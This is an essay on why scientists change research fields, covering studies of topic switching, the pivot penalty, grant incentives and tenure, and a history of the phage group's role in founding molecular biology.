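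Top researchers don't necessarily change topic often, although prizewinners have a taste for novelty. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018), Zeng, Shen and colleagues studied 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals. They grouped each physicist's papers into topics by shared references, then calculated how often consecutive papers were on different topics. The 10% of physicists with the most citations per paper switched less than average at every career stage. The most productive 10% switched less than average in their first 12 years and more after that.

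*Become a better you* (2021) seems to contradict this, finding that physicists who changed direction more tended to gain more in impact. But the two studies measure different behaviour. A physicist who spends fifteen years on one topic and then fifteen on another switches only once but changes direction completely, whereas alternating between the two for thirty years would count as constant switching with no change of direction. A new discipline wants to recruit people who make the first kind of move, so the low switching rate of highly cited physicists is not good evidence that they would refuse to come. However, Nature Asia reports other research that found the impact of new work falls the further a researcher moves.

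*Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics* (2022) finds that highly cited scientists are more likely than others to bring collaborators with them when they take up a new topic. Their new collaborators also tend to be highly cited. One such scientist could therefore raise a small field's talent density by more than their own arrival would, by bringing in people they already know, even if the field attracts no one else.

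### Why new ideas struggle in very large fields

A researcher with an original idea has a reason to avoid the largest fields, even though they have the most readers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined about 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published in it each year, not the number of people working in it.

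Chu and Evans propose two reasons why large fields might be slow to accept new ideas. First, readers who can't keep up with the number of new papers judge each one by its relation to a few famous ones, so authors present their work as an extension of those and avoid ideas that don't fit. Second, new ideas interfere with one another when many arrive at once, which Chu and Evans compare to grains falling on a sandpile. If the grains fall slowly, one grain can start an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall quickly, many small slides disrupt each other and none spreads far.

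The citation records fit this account. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the least-cited half's share had fallen from 44% to just over 20%. The table gives estimates across all subjects.

| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
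| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% (papers from 1980) | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |

The last row uses the disruption index, which is positive if later papers cite a paper without its sources more often than with them. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), a critique of a different study, disputes that the index measures innovation. The other two rows do not depend on the index.

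The second row covers only the few papers that succeed, so it may be less encouraging for large fields than it looks. In small fields, a good paper could gain readers over many years as researchers found it through each other's references. In the largest fields, papers that became famous did so almost at once. That probably helps famous researchers, whose papers get attention on the day they appear, and harms unknown ones. A very large field may therefore be more attractive to researchers who are already famous than to those who hope to become famous.

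Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out other causes. In the *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, they consider whether a field's age is responsible. Researchers in a young field might try many directions until they find a productive one, after which the field both settles down and grows. Chu and Evans still found an effect of size after controlling for time. A field may also still be progressing when its list of famous papers is stable. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a way to measure protein, has ranked first every year since 1982, while the subject has changed a great deal.

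All of this gives ambitious people a reason to enter a field before it becomes large, but none of it measures where researchers went. *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2008) gives another reason to enter early. In some areas, the earliest papers receive so many citations that an author would do better to write the first paper than the best one. Other areas show no such advantage, and in those that do, a few later papers overcome it.

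### Recent studies of researchers and emerging topics

In library and information science, senior scholars turned sharply towards text mining and social media analysis after 2010, according to *Evolution of Research Method Usage Across the Academic Careers* (2026). Many senior scholars are not top researchers, though. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) finds that the scientists closest to emerging areas work disproportionately at Chinese institutions, but it compares countries, not researchers of different standing.

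*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) is the closest study to this question. Bao, Lu and Li followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, in the ten years before deep learning took over the field. They scored how similar each person's new papers were to their earlier ones, from 0 to 100, using software that compares the meaning of titles and abstracts.

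Successful researchers seemed slower to change direction. For each extra paper a researcher had published in the previous year, their new work was about 3 points closer to their old work. Citations mattered much less, with a rise of 10 percentile points in the previous year's citation ranking associated with a difference of only 0.15 points. Bao and colleagues suggest that productive researchers have more output to lose by changing direction. After 2012, researchers who stayed closest to their earlier work published more papers, but those papers ranked lower in citations.

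This is weaker evidence about top researchers than it first appears. The estimates compare each person's more and less successful years, not eminent researchers with obscure ones, and they combine the years before and after 2012. Some researchers were also already working on deep learning and had little need to change, so a pioneer of the new methods and an expert who ignored them could both score high for similarity to their own earlier work.

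Bao and colleagues also argue that a sudden change in methods can make room for less established researchers while the leading figures are still active, because it makes the leaders' expertise less valuable. In the life sciences, by contrast, Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders entered a field after one of its stars had died.

None of these recent studies separates the effect of size from that of density. Deep learning simultaneously gained researchers, well-known figures and evidence that its methods worked, so even a complete record of who joined and when would not show why they joined.

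## What does changing field cost an established researcher?

Bao and colleagues suggested that productive machine learning researchers were slow to change direction because they had more output to lose. Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured this loss across science, using American patents and about 26 million papers. They found that the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less impact their new work has.

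### How large is the penalty?

Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers had moved by comparing the journals a paper cites with the journals its authors had cited before. The score is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the lists have no journal in common. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, scores 0.5.

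About 7.4% of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5% for their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Journals were also less likely to publish work far from an author's earlier research, and the penalty for such work has grown over the past five decades.

These figures are for single papers rather than whole careers. A chemist who moves into neuroscience and stays there makes one large pivot and then many small ones, so most of the loss may fall on the first few papers. That could explain why *Become a better you* found that physicists who changed direction more tended to gain in impact.

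People may also change subject because their work is going badly, which would make moving look more harmful than it is. Hill, Yin and colleagues therefore studied moves prompted by outside events. Some scientists shifted towards other subjects after a journal retracted a paper they had built on. Others, from many fields, turned to COVID-19 in 2020, often moving far from their usual work. The penalty appeared in both cases. COVID-19 papers received unusually many citations because demand for them was high, but those by authors who had moved furthest did less well than the rest. An urgent new subject can therefore reward newcomers, especially those from nearby fields.

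The penalty also appeared at every career stage, among both more and less productive researchers, and regardless of their collaborations or funding. Productivity is only a rough guide to reputation, but these results give eminent researchers little reason to think they would avoid the penalty.

### Difficult subjects or doubtful gatekeepers?

*Risky Business*, an article from FQxI, which funds research on fundamental questions, attributes the penalty to the difficulty of working in an unfamiliar subject, not to hostility from the people already there. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that difficulty is the whole explanation. It finds that PhD applicants who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage in admissions, even though they don't yet have expertise or a professional reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes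 in the new discipline removed about three-quarters of this disadvantage. Since a letter doesn't add to what the applicant knows, much of the disadvantage may come from doubts about the applicant that a trusted insider can settle. But applicants who can get such a letter may also know the subject better, and the study calls its finding about letters suggestive.

Students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so the admissions committees' doubts had some basis.

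The biologist Brandon Ogbunu objects, in the FQxI article, that foundational work comes from people who pivot. He could be right even if the average penalty for pivoting is large. Papers that start a new subject are far rarer than papers in the top 5%, so a study of the top 5% could easily miss them. The failure to find an advantage among doctoral students is weak evidence against Ogbunu, since few people start a new subject early in their careers.

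### How much money would make a scientist move?

The papers in these studies come from people who did move. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates what it would take to persuade others. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics in open competitions, but the agency also publishes calls for research on particular subjects, with money set aside for them. Scientists' decisions about whether to answer these calls show how far they will move and for how much money.

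Myers scored how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers, using PubMed's method for finding related articles. This produced about 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call.

Scientists were more likely to apply if a call was similar to their own work or offered more money, but similarity mattered much more. A one-standard-deviation difference in similarity had roughly three to nine times the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in money, depending on how Myers measured similarity and whether he allowed for competition. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call for research on a new subject will therefore mostly attract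 people already working on something very similar.

Money also has less effect because it attracts competitors. When Myers accounted for the number of competitors each scientist could expect, the estimated effect of money rose by about 70% to 90%. Kitcher described the same crowding among scientists competing for a prize rather than a research budget.

Persuading a scientist to move by one standard deviation requires four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). If an extra $1 million quadruples the funding, the starting amount must be about $333,000 a year.

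Myers illustrates how short such a move is with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys. The virologist could next test a dengue vaccine or a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, both in the same species. The second project is one standard deviation further from the virologist's earlier work. If the dengue project came with $333,000 a year, the second would need about $1.33 million a year to be equally attractive. Developing a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses is one standard deviation further still. If the same ratio applied again, that project would need about $5.3 million a year, even though it is still virology. Myers estimated the price of small moves, so this last figure is only an illustration, but it suggests that paying people to change discipline could be extremely expensive.

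The fourfold increase is in expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A funder could therefore achieve this increase without larger grants by accepting 80% of applicants instead of 20%.

Changing field may cost less outside biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, while a mathematician who changes topic can keep the same office and computer. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* also notes that a shortage of reagents, the chemicals used in experiments, may prevent researchers from moving to work on diseases that are more common in poor countries.

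The estimate may also be too high because of how the NIH chooses subjects for its calls. Staff told Myers that they used calls to fund subjects in which the agency had no active grants. If scientists had neglected those subjects because they were dull or unpromising, some of the extra money would compensate them for that rather than for the distance. Pressure from Congress could make the estimate too low, since it tends to favour diseases with good scientific opportunities.

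Myers found that the scientists who pursued these targeted grants might be productive enough to more than make up for the high extra cost.

### When the old field pushes people out

Researchers give up less by leaving a field that has little left to offer them. *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (Ben-David and Collins, 1966) uses this idea to explain how experimental psychology became a profession in nineteenth-century Germany. Physiology had expanded quickly in the middle of the century. By the 1870s fairly young professors held most of its chairs, so an ambitious physiologist might wait decades for one. Philosophy had more openings but less scientific prestige.

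A physiologist who took a philosophy chair therefore gained a post but lost standing. He could recover that standing by applying physiology's experimental methods to philosophers' questions about the mind, which Ben-David and Collins called "role-hybridization". Their main example was Wilhelm Wundt, who worked in physiology at Heidelberg before taking philosophy chairs at Zurich in 1874 and Leipzig in 1875. His Leipzig laboratory trained psychologists from many countries. Ben-David and Collins argued that ideas alone could not explain the new profession, because scientists had studied sensation experimentally for years without creating one. France and Britain also had able people interested in psychology, but not the same combination of scarce physiology chairs and available philosophy chairs.

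On this account, neither talent density nor field size attracted psychology's founder to the discipline, since there was hardly any field to join. The number of posts in philosophy did matter.

The historian Dorothy Ross challenged this history a year later in *On the origins of psychology* (1967). Wundt did not want psychology to become a separate discipline, and he published a pamphlet in 1913 arguing against it. Other founders, such as Carl Stumpf and Georg Elias Müller, had trained in philosophy, so they had not left physiology because it was crowded. German psychologists also continued to hold philosophy chairs well into the twentieth century. The theory therefore explains Wundt's move into philosophy better than it explains why a separate profession followed.

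Physicists have left their fields for similar reasons more recently. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid-career pivot* (2024) describes Larry Abbott, a particle theorist who moved into neuroscience in the 1980s after realising that new data in particle physics would be slow to arrive. Geoffrey West, another particle theorist, turned to biology in the early 1990s, partly because the United States had cancelled a giant particle accelerator. Mark Raizen stopped working on cold atoms in grids of light after more than a decade, and told the magazine that crowded fields made him "claustrophobic".

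Some mathematicians may now feel this kind of push because of AI's success in their field, but it does not determine where people go. Abbott happened to visit the laboratory of the neuroscientist Eve Marder, who became his mentor. Publishing with Marder also made him credible to other neuroscientists. West, whose male relatives had tended to die young, wanted to understand ageing and found a biologist, James Brown, to work with. Anyone recruiting for neuroscience or biology would have done best to talk to people who were already restless, at the time they were deciding what to do next.

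### Which risks does tenure remove?

Tenure protects a researcher's job and salary if a new direction fails. In *Tenure and research trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 12,000 American academics in 15 disciplines and found that publication rates rose steeply until just before tenure. After tenure, output stayed high in laboratory subjects such as biology but fell in subjects such as mathematics and sociology. Tenured academics produced more novel work but fewer highly cited papers.

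These changes followed the year of tenure and not just age, since people at the same career stage changed at different times if they had received tenure at different times. One would expect this combination of more novelty and fewer citations if tenured academics accept a pivot penalty that was too risky for them earlier. However, some of the fall in citations may come from less effort, and novel work within a discipline is a much smaller step than leaving it.

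Job security may also determine whether research money affects risk-taking. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features and asked how each would change their research. Longer grants made them more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A five-year grant gives little protection to someone whose university will decide in three years whether to keep them. These are survey answers, and the same people might behave differently with real money.

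In Myers's NIH data, scientists the agency classed as new investigators made up 20% of applicants to targeted calls, which fund particular subjects, and 26% of applicants to open competitions. Early-career scientists were therefore not the main group the targeted calls attracted, even though they had less invested in their old topics.

Tenured researchers still face risks when they change field, and the most prominent lose the most status. Alexie Leauthaud, an astrophysicist who has taken up climate adaptation, told Physics Today that people who switch may not fit into any department and may miss promotions. Raizen warned that they may be cited less and lose momentum. Mark Bowick, who moved from string theory towards soft matter, said that newcomers stop getting invitations to give talks and are "like a beginning graduate student", while their former colleagues think they are "washed up".

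But eminent researchers often have more money to experiment with. Raizen could use unrestricted funds from an endowed chair. Abbott began in neuroscience with no grants or students in the subject, but the US Department of Energy, which had funded his particle physics, tolerated the change until he won a neuroscience grant. The department might have been less patient with a less established physicist.

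The best mathematicians seem willing to accept lower output once they have won their field's highest honour. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran compared Fields Medallists with similarly gifted mathematicians who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, but then the winners published less and spent more time on unfamiliar topics. Unlike tenure, a medal gives its winner a reputation that a few poor years cannot take away.

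Many researchers reduce the risk by moving gradually. Leauthaud spends about three-quarters of her research time on astrophysics and the rest on climate adaptation. Raizen considers this the safe way to switch, but warns that people lose interest in their old subject as the new one absorbs them, which makes it harder to motivate students. Gradual moves also make a new field's size harder to measure, because a famous researcher who publishes in it may work in it only one day a week.

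### Paying established researchers to retrain

A few funders cover some of the cost of changing field. In 2022 the Simons Foundation, an American charity that supports mathematics and science, launched its Pivot Fellowship for researchers with a record of success in a quantitative subject. Fellows spend a year with a mentor in a different field. The foundation pays their salary and $10,000 for travel and other expenses, and gives the mentor $50,000 for research. Afterwards, fellows can apply for up to $1.5 million over five years to continue in the new field.

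The fellowship addresses several of these costs at once. Nabil Iqbal, a string theorist at Durham University, had been trying to get into machine learning but had too much teaching to learn a new subject. The fellowship gave him a year in Amsterdam without teaching. Viviana Acquaviva, an astrophysicist who spent her fellowship on climate science, valued her mentor's introductions to other people. Albion Lawrence, who went from string theory to physical oceanography, said he was having more fun.

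These accounts come from people who wanted to change and spoke during or soon after their fellowships, so they are weak evidence that the programme causes lasting moves. Iqbal was not sure he would leave string theory. Alyssa Picchini Schaffer, who designed the programme, also sees value in fellows taking what they have learned back to their original field. A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection, and count how many in each group were publishing in the new field five years later.

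The fellowship's follow-on award is worth at most $300,000 a year, less than a third of the extra money Myers estimated it would take to move a typical biomedical scientist by one standard deviation, yet the fellows move much further than that. Myers's estimate is for scientists in general, most of whom are content where they are, while a fellowship attracts the few who already want to change field but lack the time, money or contacts to do it. A new discipline that needs ten leading researchers only has to find ten such people.

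The supply of mentors may limit retraining more than money does. The Simons Foundation expects to choose only seven to ten fellows a year, and it can look for mentors across all of science. If ten established researchers retrained at once in a field of fifty people, and each had a different mentor, a fifth of the field would have to serve as mentors. For this reason a large field is easier to enter than a small one, however good the small field's members are.

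## What drew scientists into early molecular biology?

A few experts cannot personally mentor every newcomer to their field, but they can teach several at once. Starting in 1945, scientists who studied bacteriophages, or phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, did this through a summer course. Historians call these scientists the phage group, and some of them became founders of molecular biology, which explains living things through the structure and behaviour of large molecules such as DNA. The group was so small at first that we can estimate how many colleagues each famous member found on arriving.

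### Two people, then three

Max Delbrück was a young German physicist who had grown bored with physics, according to *Luria Delbruck jackpots and epiphanies* on the genetics blog Genes to Genomes. In 1935 he and two colleagues published a paper on the nature of genes. He later went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship, planning to study fruit flies. A chance conversation there introduced him to phages, according to *Deep Reads*, a guide to books on the history of molecular genetics.

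Delbrück was drawn to phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, mostly for practical reasons. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir from the National Academies Press, describes how a Caltech researcher named Ellis showed him the simple materials and methods needed. Each phage leaves a small clear patch on a layer of bacteria, so a researcher can count viruses by eye. An infected bacterium releases about 200 new phages within half an hour, so experiments on reproduction are quick. Delbrück and Ellis wrote one paper together, in 1939, and Delbrück then continued without him.

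At the end of 1940, Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian doctor and recent refugee who was studying phages in New York. According to *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (National Academy of Sciences, 1993), Luria later said that probably nobody else was then studying phages with the questions of molecular biology in mind. Other people had studied phages for more than twenty years, but few were asking what phages could reveal about genes. The size of the field in 1940 therefore depends on whether one counts everyone who studied phages or only those who did so to learn about genes.

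The two men's best-known experiment shows what a physicist could contribute. A few bacteria in a large culture usually survive a phage attack, and their descendants are resistant. Either contact with the phage makes some bacteria resistant, or resistant mutants are already present. To find out which, Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, exposing each to phages and counting the survivors. If each culture has 100 million bacteria, and contact gives each bacterium a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming resistant, nearly every culture would have between about 4 and 16 survivors. But a mutation ten generations earlier would leave about 1,000 resistant descendants, so if mutation is the cause, a few cultures should have far more survivors than the rest.

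Delbrück sent back a full mathematical theory two weeks after Luria wrote to him about the idea. The numbers of resistant bacteria varied as the mutation theory predicted, and Luria and Delbrück's 1943 paper gave the first real evidence that bacteria inherit traits through genes.

Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St Louis who had already published on phages, visited Delbrück in January 1943. Hershey, Delbrück and Luria became the core of the group, which Delbrück joked consisted of two enemy aliens and "another misfit in society". They shared a Nobel Prize in 1969, but in 1943 none of them was an obvious star. Delbrück was a physics instructor at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, where he had no biology students and recruited only one other phage researcher, A. H. Doermann.

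### A summer course for newcomers

Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, which made their results hard to compare. Delbrück negotiated an agreement, the "phage treaty", to concentrate on seven phages that all infected the same strain of bacteria. A newcomer could then build on everyone else's results, so a handful of people had some of the benefits of a larger field.

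The course began the following summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory on Long Island. The sociologist Mullins (1972) studied the group in *The development of a scientific specialty*. In a passage quoted in Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), Mullins explains that without the course, Delbrück would not have had enough students soon enough to maintain the momentum of his and Luria's discoveries.

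Delbrück was the main teacher for the first three years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. This would have been easy for a physicist and harder for many biologists. The course therefore made it easier for people who already had the right mathematics to change field, and taught them the laboratory methods they lacked.

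About 130 people took the first ten courses, and the National Academies Press memoir reports that at least 30 of them (23%) became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. If these 30 were spread evenly over the ten years, the course had produced about 24 such researchers by 1952, roughly half as many as attended that year's international phage meeting. Some would probably have entered the field anyway, since people who give up part of a summer to study a subject are usually already interested in it. Nobody seems to have compared them with similar people who did not take the course.

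### How many people were there when each one joined?

Delbrück also organised regular phage meetings. Only eight people came to the first, in Nashville in 1947. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent, quoted on the reference website History of Information, recalled that "fifty or so stalwarts" attended the first international symposium, at the Abbey of Royaumont near Paris in 1952. The table lists some well-known scientists who entered the field between these dates.

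| Scientist | Joined | Position at the time | Size of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador Luria | End of 1940 | Recent refugee, already studying phages | Delbrück |
| Alfred Hershey | 1943 | Microbiologist, already studying phages | Delbrück, Luria and a few collaborators |
| James Watson | 1947 | Luria's doctoral student | Eight at the first phage meeting |
| Leo Szilard | 1947 | Eminent physicist | Eight at the first phage meeting |
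| Seymour Benzer and Gunther Stent | By summer 1948 | Newly qualified in physics and physical chemistry | Between the 8 of 1947 and the 50 of 1952 |
| Jean Weigle | 1948 | Head of a physics institute in Geneva | Between the 8 of 1947 and the 50 of 1952 |

Eight is probably too low for 1947, because not everyone interested would have travelled to Nashville. At an average of 13 students a year, about 39 people had taken the course by the end of that summer. Even if all of them had stayed, the group would have been tiny compared with physics or biochemistry. Its size cannot have attracted the founders, and probably did not attract Watson, Benzer or Stent.

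By 1969 molecular biology as a whole was much larger. In Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's annual report, *CSHL AR 1969* (1969), Watson, by then the director, roughly estimated that there were slightly over 2,500 molecular biologists worldwide. He based this on the number of people who had passed through the laboratory in one summer. He expected more universities to offer courses and perhaps create departments as a result. Someone entering the field in 1969 could therefore have come for the jobs, but that would make little sense as an explanation for someone entering in 1947.

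### A group that few people stayed in

Mullins describes four stages in the growth of a specialty. First, a few scientists adopt a similar view of a problem, perhaps without knowing one another. They then form a network, mostly of pairs and groups of three who talk or work together. The network becomes a cluster when its members see themselves as a group and recruit students. If those students spread to other institutions and the subject gains regular training and jobs, it becomes a specialty.

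The phage group changed from a network to a cluster with the phage course. In Harvey's account of Mullins, systematic recruiting began in 1946, but the Long Island Biological Association's *Annual Report of the Biological Laboratory* (1945) already lists a course on bacteriophages. Recruitment was highest in the network stage, and over 40% of the group were physicists. Turnover was also high, and even most of the earliest members left phage work.

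Mullins concluded that the network had not formed around "a very few, continuously productive, founders", which counts against the idea that a few stars held it together. But in a passage quoted in the National Academies Press memoir, Mullins also thought it likely that a developing cluster needs someone with Delbrück's "charismatic force of personality" to generate excitement. These claims could both be true if Delbrück attracted people who soon moved on to other problems. In that case, the number of people who entered the field or attended a meeting would be weak evidence of how many stayed.

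Harvey criticises Mullins for treating the phage group as a definite body when people named it only later, and for relying mainly on secondary sources. If historians drew up the membership list after the field succeeded, they could easily have left out people who tried phage work and abandoned it. So the true turnover may have been even higher, and the share of physicists is also uncertain.

Scientists joined the phage group slowly until 1945 and faster afterwards. This pattern resembles Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person joins once enough others have, but the change coincided with the end of the war and the first phage course, not with the arrival of a leading researcher.

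### Delbrück's reputation and the move to Caltech

By the end of 1946, Cold Spring Harbor, Caltech, the University of Illinois and the University of Manchester had all offered Delbrück senior posts, and Vanderbilt had promised him everything he wanted if he stayed. Caltech's offer of a chair in biology arrived on 11 December, and he accepted it on 27 December. Recruits from both physics and biology soon followed.

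This later period offers some evidence that a famous scientist drew people into the field. Watson said that his main reason for entering it was the "legendary figure" of Delbrück, whom he had encountered in Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?*. Even so, he chose to do his doctorate with Luria, when the only other scientist in Luria's laboratory was Renato Dulbecco, according to the encyclopedia article *Phage group*. Watson did not meet Delbrück until 1948. A scientist's reputation can evidently draw people into a field from a distance, but they still have to find a place in a particular laboratory.

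Weigle was already an established physicist when he left the field and joined Delbrück's Caltech group as a research associate. Caltech's magazine calls him "a fugitive from physics". Delbrück's presence probably mattered to him, but his dissatisfaction with physics may have mattered too.

Meeting the phage group was not always enough to draw a scientist into the field. The French microbiologist André Lwoff attended the 1946 Cold Spring Harbor symposium, found the phage researchers stimulating and "swallowed everything with enthusiasm". But he never took the phage course, and did not start his own work on phages hidden inside bacteria until about 1949.

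Delbrück's influence could also narrow the field. According to *Delbruck*, an article in Caltech's magazine Engineering and Science, biologists asked themselves for 30 years, "What will Max think of it?" In a review of *The American Phage Group* (2023), by the molecular biologist and historian William Summers, Arun (2024) reports that the group excluded lysogeny because it interfered with their agenda. In lysogeny, which Lwoff studied in Paris, a phage's DNA lies dormant in a bacterium and passes to its descendants. The exclusion did not last, since Weigle later made a phage that behaves this way one of the main subjects at Caltech. But it resembles what Azoulay and colleagues found in established subfields, where fewer outsiders entered when insiders had more ideas in common.

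### Did a book bring physicists into biology?

Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, published *What Is Life?* in 1944. It popularised Delbrück's early ideas about the gene, and many histories credit it with bringing physicists into biology. Some links are direct; Neville Symonds, for example, studied wave mechanics with Schrödinger in Dublin and then worked with Delbrück at Caltech.

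But the book came out too late to influence Delbrück, Luria or Hershey, and it does not mention phages. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, also reports the historian Edward Yoxen's argument that people reinterpreted the book after the genetic code was discovered. Yoxen thinks that early readers took it to be mainly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics, and that its mention of a hereditary "codescript" was brief. If so, some scientists may have remembered the book as more influential than it was.

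Stent gave a more romantic explanation. He said physicists hoped to find paradoxes in biology that would lead to new laws of physics, as earlier paradoxes had led to quantum mechanics. The physicist Niels Bohr had inspired this hope in his lecture "Light and Life". Olby accepts it as a motive for Delbrück and Stent, but apparently for no other molecular biologist. The motive is still important because Delbrück started the group, and he came for a problem he could not study in physics.

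### Were physicists trying to leave physics?

Another common explanation is physicists' unease after the atomic bomb. Szilard seems to fit it, since he had worked on the bomb project and took the phage course in 1947, but Harvey describes him and Delbrück already discussing a move into biology in 1933 and 1934. Delbrück and Luria had also tired of their original subjects before the war.

This partly fits Frickel and Gross's theory that new movements begin with dissatisfied, high-status researchers, but the founders of the phage group had little status. The high proportion of physicists among later recruits is weak evidence of discontent with physics, because the course suited their skills and the subject offered interesting problems even to those who were happy in physics.

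### Rockefeller money and new instruments

Delbrück could not have worked on phages as he did without the Rockefeller Foundation's support. Warren Weaver ran the foundation's programme in experimental biology from 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and named the subject "molecular biology" in 1938. When Delbrück's fellowship ended, war had made it almost impossible for him to return to his job in Berlin. The foundation advised him to take a post at Vanderbilt and paid half his salary, on condition that half his time be kept free for biological research.

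Delbrück, like the Simons fellows, already wanted to change fields, so the foundation did not have to persuade him to leave physics. Half an instructor's salary was enough to let him avoid going back.

The Rockefeller Foundation credits Weaver's networking and targeted grants with launching molecular biology. The Foundation has an obvious reason to judge its own grants favourably, and the money doesn't explain why phages in particular attracted scientists. *A Report on Scientific Branch-Creation*, an account of Weaver's programme, says that he began moving much of his division's funding to agriculture in the early 1950s. Molecular biology kept growing, so it must have had other sources of support by then.

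New instruments do less to explain what drew the founders than what drew later researchers. Delbrück and Luria needed bacteria, dishes and statistics for their most famous experiment. Stent recalled that radioactive tracers and ultracentrifuges became easier to obtain after 1945 and sped up progress. Researchers could now follow a phage's DNA and protein separately, and by 1952 they knew that a phage injects its DNA into a bacterium and leaves its protein coat behind. Maloy writes in *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* that new methods often let researchers answer questions they previously couldn't. The phage course taught such methods, so it is hard to say whether students came for the techniques, the question or the teachers.

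A tractable problem is the only one of these causes that applies at every stage. It attracted Delbrück when he had no colleagues in the subject, gave him and Luria a quick success, and allowed the course to turn a physicist into a useful researcher fairly quickly. But someone has to notice a tractable system, and physicists had taken no interest in phages even though people had known about them since the 1910s.

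### Cambridge and Paris

The phage group was one of several that contributed to molecular biology. Researchers at Cambridge used X-rays to work out the three-dimensional structure of large molecules. Their leader, Lawrence Bragg, had won a Nobel Prize in 1915, so this group had an undisputed star from the beginning. It included people from different subjects, such as Max Perutz from chemistry and Francis Crick from physics. In 1953 Crick proposed the double-helix structure of DNA with Watson, who had come from the phage group.

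The Cambridge group is therefore a better example of younger scientists working under someone already famous than the phage group is. But Bragg also controlled a laboratory's posts and equipment, and his fame may have mattered less to the younger scientists than the chance to do the work.

In Paris, Lwoff's department at the Pasteur Institute existed before its members met the Americans. His colleague Elie Wollman went to work at Caltech, and many of the American phage researchers later spent time in Paris. François Jacob and Jacques Monod, both trained in biology, later explained how some genes control others. Paris attracted American visitors partly because researchers there had developed their own subject.

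### Who deserves the credit?

Participants wrote much of the early history. The best-known collection, *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology* (1966), edited by John Cairns, Stent and Watson, puts the phage group at the centre. Arun describes it more as a celebration of Delbrück's life and achievements than as an account of the field's origins. Contributors to such a book are likely to remember Delbrück as the reason they joined the field, and people who left disappointed are unlikely to contribute.

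When Stent claimed that the phage group was the chief root of molecular biology, John Kendrew of Cambridge replied that there were two roots, the Americans who studied genetic information and the British who studied structure. Biochemists felt that both versions ignored them, and one complained that molecular biologists were practising biochemistry "without a licence". Olby agrees that biochemists supplied essential techniques, including ways to separate molecules and work out their sequences. He also points out that most of the founders were not trained as physicists.

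Later historians have widened the story. Kay's *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993) places Delbrück's group and Linus Pauling's work on proteins in the context of Caltech's larger plans and the Rockefeller Foundation's support. Pnina Abir-Am argues that physicists used their high status and their instruments to take over parts of biology, but that the field succeeded through biological thinking. Olby accepts that status played a part but is not convinced that the physicists lacked biological ideas. Summers's book includes lesser-known members of the phage group and researchers in other countries, although Arun finds it odd that its subtitle still calls the group "the founders of molecular biology".

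Most of this dispute is about who made molecular biology successful rather than why people joined the phage group, but it does affect how to measure the field. If molecular biology includes the protein chemists, X-ray specialists and plant virus researchers of the 1930s, it was never as small as two people. Phage researchers also held jobs in existing disciplines. Delbrück taught physics before he became a professor of biology, and Hershey worked at a medical school. Olby notes that molecular biology acquired few of the usual features of a discipline, such as its own societies and congresses. A young scientist could join the phage group without depending on it for a career, so its small size deterred people less than it would have in a field cut off from established departments.

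### Stars in hindsight, and the groups nobody remembers

The phage group's later Nobel Prizes do not show that talent density attracted scientists to it. When Watson joined Luria's laboratory, its three scientists were Luria, Dulbecco and Watson himself. All three later won Nobel Prizes, but none had one in 1947, so the prizes could not have been Watson's reason for joining.

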